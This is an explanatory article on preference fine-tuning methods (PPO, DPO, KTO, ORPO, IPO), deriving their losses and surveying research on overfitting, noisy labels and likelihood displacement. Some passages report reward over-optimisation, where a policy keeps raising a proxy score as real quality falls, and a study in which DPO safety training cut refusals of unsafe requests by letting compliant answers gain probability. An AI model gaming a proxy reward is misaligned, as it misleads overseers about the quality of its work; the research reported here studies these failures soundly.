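# Why PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO overfit preference data and miss fine-grained value targets

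## How PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO learn from preferences

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model to people's judgements of which answers are better. This comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Four methods have been widely used. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, is a general reinforcement learning method, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, trains directly on the judgements, without a separate scoring model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), from 2024, works with a simple good-or-bad label for each answer. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), also from 2024, combines preference training with SFT.

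A model can learn to agree with nearly every judgement in its training data and still write worse answers than it did before training. A judgement that one answer is better also doesn't show how much better it is. Both problems start in the loss functions, the formulas that training minimizes.

### One preference pair and the Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. One answer is to blot the stain and wash it in cold water with a mild detergent. The other is to use hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. A labeller prefers the first answer. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen (winning) answer and $y_l$ the rejected (losing) one.

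To train on such a pair, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 2 gives 88%.

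The model restricts what preferences can look like. If people choose answer A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, the model requires them to choose A over C 88% of the time. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that preferences fit the model exactly when, for every three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over C equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus the log-odds of choosing B over C. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Preferences can fail this condition even when everyone agrees on the order A, B, C, and a larger neural network does not fix the failure.

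A reward model is a separate network that learns the scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the preference pairs. If the network scores the cold-water answer at 1.2 and the bleach answer at 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 69%, and the loss is 0.37. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give exactly the same loss, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. OpenAI's InstructGPT project had to fix it by hand: Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, shifted the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. Their labellers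 ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

### PPO: write, score, update

With a reward model in hand, the developers can score any answer to any prompt. They then train the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

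Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The KL penalty is $\beta$ times this divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes the same departure from the reference model more heavily. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

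PPO approaches this objective by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for tasks such as simulated robots and Atari games. On a language model it runs in a loop:

1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. These prompts need no human labels, and InstructGPT used 31,000 of them.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the KL penalty takes something off at every token (a word or piece of a word).
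3. A second learned network, the value function $V$, predicts how much reward is still to come at each point in the answer. Comparing that prediction with what happened gives each token an advantage, an estimate of how much better the token was than expected.
4. The policy makes its well-judged tokens more probable and its poorly judged tokens less probable, within limits, and the loop starts again.

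The advantage comes from a chain of one-step surprises. If $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first tokens of the answer, and $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$, then

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\kappa\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\kappa)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that reduce the weight of later surprises.

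The limits in the last step are PPO's own contribution. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy as it now stands, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ often set to 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the gain stops growing once the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, so one lucky answer cannot drag the policy far in a single round. If an update has moved the policy the wrong way, the clip does not apply, and the objective still pulls the policy back. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with 0 as the score of a random policy and 1 as the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

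PPO on a language model therefore constrains the policy in two ways. Clipping keeps it near its previous version, and the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. The policy never trains on the labelled pair itself in this loop, so the human judgement about the wool jumper reaches it only through the reward model's scores.

### DPO: the same objective without the loop

Rafailov and colleagues start from the same KL-penalised objective and show in three steps that a loss on the preference pairs alone has the same best policy.

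First, find the best policy for a given reward. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Some algebra turns the objective for one prompt into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself: the reference model, reweighted towards answers with high reward. This formula alone is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could write.

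Second, solve the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Third, put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters there, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can compute. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown best policy, and write $h_\theta$ for an answer's log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The DPO loss is then

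$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the reward-model loss, but instead of a separate network's score it uses the implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this.

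Suppose that, with $\beta = 0.1$, the cold-water answer in the jumper pair has a log-ratio of +2 after some training, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The bleach answer has a log-ratio of −3, which puts it at about one twentieth of its original probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the scaled margin is 0.5. The predicted chance of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47. At the start of training, when the policy was identical to the reference model, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

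The gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of the next update, is

$$-\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

for one pair, with $\hat{r}$ for the implicit reward. Training moves against this gradient, so the bracket raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one. The factor in front weights the pair by how badly the policy still ranks it. In the example it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. It approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong and 0 for one that it ranks right by a wide margin. Without the weight, Rafailov and colleagues found, the language model can degenerate.

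The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 therefore give the same margin (0.5), loss and weight, even though the policy now gives the cold-water answer only 37% of its original probability. More generally, Wills and colleagues point out that both answers can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction. A fall in the preferred answer's probability during training meant to favour it is called likelihood displacement.

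### KTO: a label for each answer

Many products collect no pairs at all. A user presses thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, and no one records what the alternative would have been. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a loss for such data. They took its shape from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, with less and less sensitivity further away from it. With $h_\theta(x,y)$ again for the log-ratio, the loss is

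$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad
v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(h_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - h_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

The function $v$ gives the value of the answer. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default, set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of them applies. The $\lambda_y$ term in the loss only keeps the loss from going negative. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. In KTO, $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off, but in practice it also affects how far the policy drifts from the reference model, as in DPO.

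The reference point $z_0$ partly serves the purpose that the rejected answer serves in DPO. If the policy raises the probability of everything that resembles a good answer, $z_0$ rises too, and the good answer gains nothing. Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling new answers from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but quick to compute, and no gradient flows through it.

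KTO splits the jumper pair into a good example and a bad one. With the log-ratios from before, $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference point of 1, the cold-water answer has a value of $\sigma(0.1)$, about 0.52, and contributes a loss of 0.48. The bleach answer has a value of $\sigma(0.4)$, about 0.60, and contributes 0.40. Because $\sigma$ is flat at both ends, an example's gradient shrinks when its log-ratio is very far from the reference point in either direction. DPO differs at one of these ends, because it gives the most weight to the pairs that the policy ranks most wrongly.

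### ORPO: supervised fine-tuning with a penalty

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with an observation about supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, on the chosen answers of a preference dataset and watched the rejected answers, which it never trained on. The probability of both kinds rose together. Imitating good answers teaches a model the general style of an assistant, and bad answers share much of that style. Their remedy adds a second term to the ordinary SFT loss:

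$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}}\right], \qquad
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OR}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad
\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the negative log-probability of the chosen answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Hong and colleagues used values of 0.1 to 0.25 on their larger models. They average the log-probability over the answer's tokens, so $P_\theta$ is a typical probability per token rather than the probability of the whole answer, which would be tiny for any text of normal length.

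Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 for the cold-water answer and −1.0 for the bleach answer. Then $P_\theta$ is 0.61 and 0.37, the odds are 1.54 and 0.58, and their ratio is 2.65. The odds-ratio loss is 0.32. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and an SFT loss of 0.5, also averaged per token, the total is 0.53, nearly all of it from the SFT term. The formula has no reference model, so the loss doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from where it began. Instead, the SFT term pulls the policy toward the chosen answers.

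### Offline and online training

Besides the loss, a training method depends on where its answers come from. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, which people or other models may have written long before. Online training uses answers that the current policy has just written. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as ends of a scale, based on the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. Refreshing it after every update is fully online training, never refreshing it is offline training, and anything between is semi-online.

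PPO is online by design and can make only a few updates on answers from a slightly outdated policy. Its descendant Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now widely used to train reasoning models, is also online, but it replaces the value function with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. DPO, KTO and ORPO began as offline methods, but developers can also run DPO online because its loss doesn't depend on the source of the two answers. They sample several answers from the policy and use a reward model to select the best and the worst.

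Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, classify the methods by how they model preferences, how they constrain the policy and where the answers come from. The table below uses their scheme and adds a column for the labels.

| Method | Human label | Preference model | What holds the policy back | Answers in the original form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Pairs, through a reward model | Bradley-Terry | Explicit KL penalty, plus clipping | Online |
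| DPO | Pairs | Bradley-Terry | Implicit KL penalty | Offline |
| KTO | Good or bad | Value function from prospect theory | Implicit KL penalty | Offline |
| ORPO | Pairs | Odds ratio | SFT loss, no reference model | Offline |

DPO imposes its KL constraint only implicitly. Its derivation assumes that the policy already has the optimal form for its reward, so, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, the constraint holds at the optimum but not during the training that leads there. PPO subtracts a KL penalty from the reward for every answer the policy writes, whereas the DPO loss has no term for the policy's divergence from the reference model across its own answers.

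### Three meanings of overfitting

In most of machine learning, overfitting means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Researchers who study preference training use the word, or related terms, for three different things.

One form of overfitting is memorising pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the InstructGPT comparisons together, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs and so in several updates. Putting all the comparisons for one prompt into the same update fixed this. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorisation pair by pair in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair present in 20 and absent from 5, and compared how well the model predicted the pair with and without it in training. The model memorised most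 where people had the clearest preference. A wide margin on an easy pair lowers the loss safely, so training used the model's capacity on those pairs rather than on the disputed ones. Their main model had only about a billion parameters, but a reduced run with a larger one led to the same conclusions.

A policy can also memorise the text of the answers. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) counted how often a model reproduced a training example almost word for word when a control model trained without that example did not. Models reproduced preference data more often after training with Identity Preference Optimization, a close relative of DPO, than after training through a reward model. This is consistent with how direct methods work, since they update the policy on the labelled answers themselves.

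Overfitting can also mean driving probabilities to extremes. When one answer wins every recorded comparison, the logistic loss keeps falling as the log-odds grow, so no finite margin minimises it. This applies to most pairs in a preference dataset, because they have only one label. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, work through a case in which the true scores are 1 and 0. The better answer then wins 73% of comparisons, so a single comparison picks the wrong winner 27% of the time, and the best-fitting score difference is infinite either way. DPO computes the margin from the two answers' probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, a predicted preference of 99% already requires the ratio between those probabilities to change by a factor of about $10^{20}$ from its value under the reference model.

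The remaining meaning is over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a stand-in score after real quality has begun to fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. This can happen even if the reward model has not memorised its data, because a model that predicts unseen pairs well can still give the wrong scores to the unusual answers a policy produces when it is optimised for high scores. It can also happen without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with direct methods had found the same rise and fall.

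### Ordinal and cardinal feedback

Ordinal feedback gives only the order of two answers, while cardinal feedback also measures how much better one is, on a scale where differences can be compared. The InstructGPT labellers ranked answers, which is ordinal feedback, and rated their overall quality from 1 to 7, which is closer to cardinal, but only the rankings were used to train the reward model. In a ranking, a pair gets the same label whether following the rejected answer would ruin a jumper or the answer is just a little too long.

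The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much more they value it. If everyone prefers a refund of $11 to one of $10, the fitted difference is infinite, even though the refunds differ by only a dollar.

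## Why DPO overfits comparisons it has seen only once

In the refund example, where everyone chose $11 over $10, the fitted score difference was infinite. DPO expresses score differences through the probabilities of the answers, so an infinite difference gives the losing answer a probability of zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) shows that this is the normal case when a dataset has one label per pair, and that the KL penalty does not prevent it. The paper also proposes a modified loss, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), whose best margin is finite.

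### Preference probabilities and log-odds

Azar and colleagues begin with preference probabilities instead of scores. For a given prompt, $p^*(y \succ y')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the answers for comparison, often an earlier version of the model. The policy should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

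Here $\Psi$ can be any function that never decreases and maps a probability of winning to a value, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, like $\beta$ in the earlier formulas.

To recover the existing methods, set $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of winning. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ are exactly $r(y) - r(y')$. Averaging over $y'$ then gives $r(y)$ minus a constant, and the objective becomes the reward-minus-KL objective that PPO maximises and from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO. The best policy is the same for all of them:

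$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y')\big)\big]\right)$$

Log-odds stretch the ends of the probability scale. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to its log-odds, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The objective therefore rewards a tiny gain near certainty about as much as a large one in the middle. If one of two answers always wins, its log-odds are infinite and the formula gives the other a probability of zero. A stronger KL penalty doesn't help, because infinity divided by any $\tau$ is still infinity.

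### Why a single comparison looks certain

Few real preferences are unanimous. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first of two answers, and that the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The log-odds of the preference are 1.39. The best policy gives the first answer a probability of 80% when $\tau = 1$ and 53% when $\tau = 10$, so a stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as intended.

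If the dataset contains only one comparison between these answers, the preference looks unanimous whichever answer won, so $\tau$ no longer has any effect. In 20% of cases the worse answer wins, and the policy that best fits the data gives the better one zero probability. More labels help only slowly, since three comparisons all agree with the majority 51% of the time, and ten still do so 11% of the time.

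Azar and colleagues expect this overfitting to be worst when there are very many possible prompts and answers, as there are for language models, because hardly any comparison will occur twice.

### The IPO loss

Their remedy is to choose a bounded $\Psi$. The simplest is the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, which makes the objective the policy's average chance of beating an answer drawn from $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. Because that chance never exceeds 1, the penalty always influences the policy.

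Maximising this directly would take reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues instead derive a loss that needs only the labelled pairs. Here, $w(y)$ is the average chance that $y$ beats an answer from $\mu$, and $h(y)$ is the log-ratio, as in the DPO loss.

1. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(w(y)/\tau)$.
2. For any two answers, the normalising constant cancels, as it did for DPO. The best policy therefore satisfies $h(y) - h(y') = \big(w(y) - w(y')\big)/\tau$.
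3. A squared loss can enforce this equation: $\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \mu}\big[\big(h(y) - h(y') - \tfrac{w(y) - w(y')}{\tau}\big)^2\big]$. Nobody knows the true values of $w$. But if both answers are independent draws from $\mu$, replacing $w(y) - w(y')$ with the recorded outcome (1 if $y$ won, 0 if it lost) changes the loss only by a constant.
4. Each labelled pair enters twice, once in each order, so the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios has targets of $1/\tau$ and 0. The average of the two squares has its minimum halfway between them.

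The result, up to scaling, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. The jumper pair had log-ratios of +2 and −3, a gap of exactly 5, so IPO would not change it. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still gives that pair a weight of 0.38 and keeps widening the gap. If the gap had reached 6, IPO would narrow it.

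Suppose the first of two answers always wins, and $\mu$ and the reference model both give each answer a probability of 50%. The first answer then beats a sample from $\mu$ 75% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and the second does so 25% of the time. IPO therefore gives the first answer a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.51 when $\tau$ is 10, 0.62 when it is 1 and 0.99 when it is 0.1. DPO gives it a probability of 1 for all three values of $\tau$.

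### Two small experiments

Azar and colleagues checked the theory on problems small enough to solve almost exactly. One had three possible answers, A, B and C, and one comparison for each pair: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained a policy with three adjustable numbers for 18,000 steps and repeated the training ten times. DPO always ended with all the probability on A, whatever the value of $\tau$. IPO stayed close to the reference model when $\tau$ was large. With a uniform reference model and $\tau = 1$, IPO's formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

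The other problem had four answers and no consistent order among the first three. The table shows each answer's chance of beating the others, along with its averages when the opponent is equally likely to be any of the four answers, including itself.

| Answer | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Average win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
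| 2 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −1.15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Azar and colleagues report that with $\tau = 0.1$, IPO favoured answer 4, which beats every other answer, while DPO favoured answer 1. They attribute DPO's choice to answer 1's single win, at 0.99. The printed matrix doesn't support this explanation, because answer 4 has both a higher average log-odds and a higher win rate. Answer 1 would need to beat answer 2 more than about 99.6% of the time to have the higher average log-odds. With evenly sampled pairs, the DPO loss ranks answers by average win rate when the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, so it should also favour answer 4. One lopsided win can outweigh several losses on a log-odds scale, but it doesn't in this matrix.

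### Why a reward model may be safer

A perfectly fitted reward model would also have infinite scores. Azar and colleagues argue that reward-based training is safer in practice because nobody fits the reward model perfectly. Regularisation keeps its scores finite even when all the labels agree, so PPO's KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), from an overlapping group of researchers, repeats the argument and adds that DPO may converge to policies that always give the same answer.

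This is an observation about common practice. The small experiments did not test it because they included no reward model. It also depends on how developers train the reward model, which can also overfit, as InstructGPT's did at first.

Early stopping is a partial substitute for DPO. The weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows, so the policy moves slowly toward the optimum, where the margin is infinite, and developers can stop training long before then. But it is hard to know when to stop. In experiments on language models, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) found that DPO's answers improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, and that the version with the lowest held-out loss did not give the best answers.

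### What IPO leaves open

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) object in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between two answers' probabilities. The policy can therefore move far from the reference model, for example by making both answers less likely, even when every pair meets its target exactly.

Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy, but only if the comparisons cover every answer that the reference model could give. Their appendix gives an example with three possible answers, where the data only compare the first two. If the first always wins and $\tau = 1$, the loss is at its minimum whenever the first answer is 1.65 times as probable as the second. A policy that gives the three answers 62%, 38% and 0% meets this condition, but so does one that gives 99% to the third answer and splits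 the rest in the same ratio. A language model's comparisons also leave out almost every possible answer. Jiang and colleagues propose adding a term that rewards the policy for reproducing the data used to train the reference model, much like the SFT term in ORPO.

IPO's result also depends on which answers people happened to compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed way of sampling answers guarantees that IPO will rank an answer first when it beats all the others. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three are equally common in the comparisons, B has an average win rate of 66% and A only 51%, so IPO prefers B. If C makes up less than about 2% of the sample, IPO prefers A. When preferences become stronger along a fixed order, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, IPO keeps that order under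 any sampling.

A finite target limits the size of the error from a wrong label, but the policy still learns the label. If the only comparison of two answers favored the worse one, IPO moves the gap to $1/(2\tau)$ in the wrong direction.

### Language models trained on wrong labels

In the small experiments, each answer had its own adjustable number. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so correct labels on similar pairs can offset a wrong one, though how well this works depends on the data. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that did or didn't fit a given character trait, and reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels. For one trait, the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy on held-out examples stayed high until a large share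 of the labels was wrong. For another, a desire to remove safety precautions, the representations were closer together, and accuracy began to fall at a much lower share of wrong labels.

The pattern was the same for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening a margin once it reaches a set size, so a finite target didn't remove the dependence on the data. Sorting statements by trait is also easier than judging long answers, and the labels in ordinary preference data are less reliable to begin with. Im and Li cite estimates that over 25% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used dataset of choices between assistant replies.

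A second pass through the same pairs gives a more direct test of overfitting, since the model sees no new information. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) ran DPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with about 20,000 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. They randomly reversed up to 30% of the training labels and left the held-out labels unchanged. To get the win rates in the table, they used a reward model to compare the policy's answers with those of a policy trained for two passes on the original labels.

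| Labels reversed | Held-out accuracy, one pass | Held-out accuracy, two passes | Win rate, one pass | Win rate, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7% | 66.7% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 33.6% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 30.1% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 26.4% | 34.5% |

With the original labels, the second pass raised held-out accuracy by two points. With 20% or 30% of the labels reversed, it lowered accuracy, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorise wrong labels, but by less than one point. Accuracy reflects little of the harm from reversed labels. After two passes, reversing 30% of them lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and win rate by 15.5 points. The second pass also improved the win rate in every row, including those where accuracy fell.

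*Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang et al., 2026) reports a larger fall in accuracy with the same base model and dataset. The corruption was harsher because it reversed the preference and also replaced both answers with answers to other prompts. Accuracy on clean held-out pairs ended at 53.9% with no corruption, 50.1% with 20% of pairs corrupted and 43.0% with 40%. The averages over all of training were higher, at 56.1%, 53.8% and 49.3%, so even the policy trained on clean data had done better earlier in the run. With 40% corruption, the policy ended up worse than chance even though most of the labels were still correct. Corruption hardly changed the ability to follow instructions, as all three policies scored about 24% on the LiveBench-IF test.

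Label smoothing gives DPO a finite best margin by treating each label as having a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The best margin is then $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 for a 10% chance. When Luo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the true share of reversed labels, the average win rate over the three noisy conditions was 36.8%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary DPO. Smoothing should have helped if infinite margins were the main source of the harm, so in these short runs on a small model, the damage seems to have come from learning in the wrong direction on some pairs.

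Finding those pairs helps more. Luo and colleagues gave each pair a weight that falls when the partly trained policy strongly disagrees with its label. The average win rate rose to 54.1%, higher than DPO reached with the original labels. The method detected only about 30% of the reversed labels and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Jia and colleagues dropped pairs whose updates conflicted with the rest of the batch. With 40% corruption, this raised final accuracy from 43.0% to 52.0%, while dropping a random tenth of the pairs left it almost unchanged at 43.3%. The effects on instruction-following tests were mixed.

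Having only one label per pair limits what any such method can do. Luo and colleagues prove that if reversed and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knew the true preference would misclassify a label with probability $1/(1 + e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true score difference. For a pair on which 80% of people agree, this probability is 20%. Recovering every reversed label among $n$ pairs requires score differences on the order of $\log n$. For 20,000 pairs, that is about 10, so all but one person in roughly 20,000 would have to agree on every pair.

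## Safety training that made the preferred answers less likely

DPO can also do harm when the labels are right. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but the share it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This happened because training made the preferred refusals less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement, and some of the probability they lost went to answers that complied.

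### How the loss can fall along with the chosen answer

Suppose training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 38. The gap between their log-ratios is 28, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled margin is 2.8 and the loss is 0.06, down from 0.69 at the start. But the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so other answers gain whatever probability the two labelled answers lose. The loss function includes only the labelled answers, so it doesn't specify which others should gain. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

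Some displacement is expected mathematically. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, which makes those answers resemble what the reference model writes. The average log-ratio across everything the reference model writes equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. Better answers can still become more likely while worse ones become less likely, because the average covers both. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that went too far by concluding from this average that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answers less likely.

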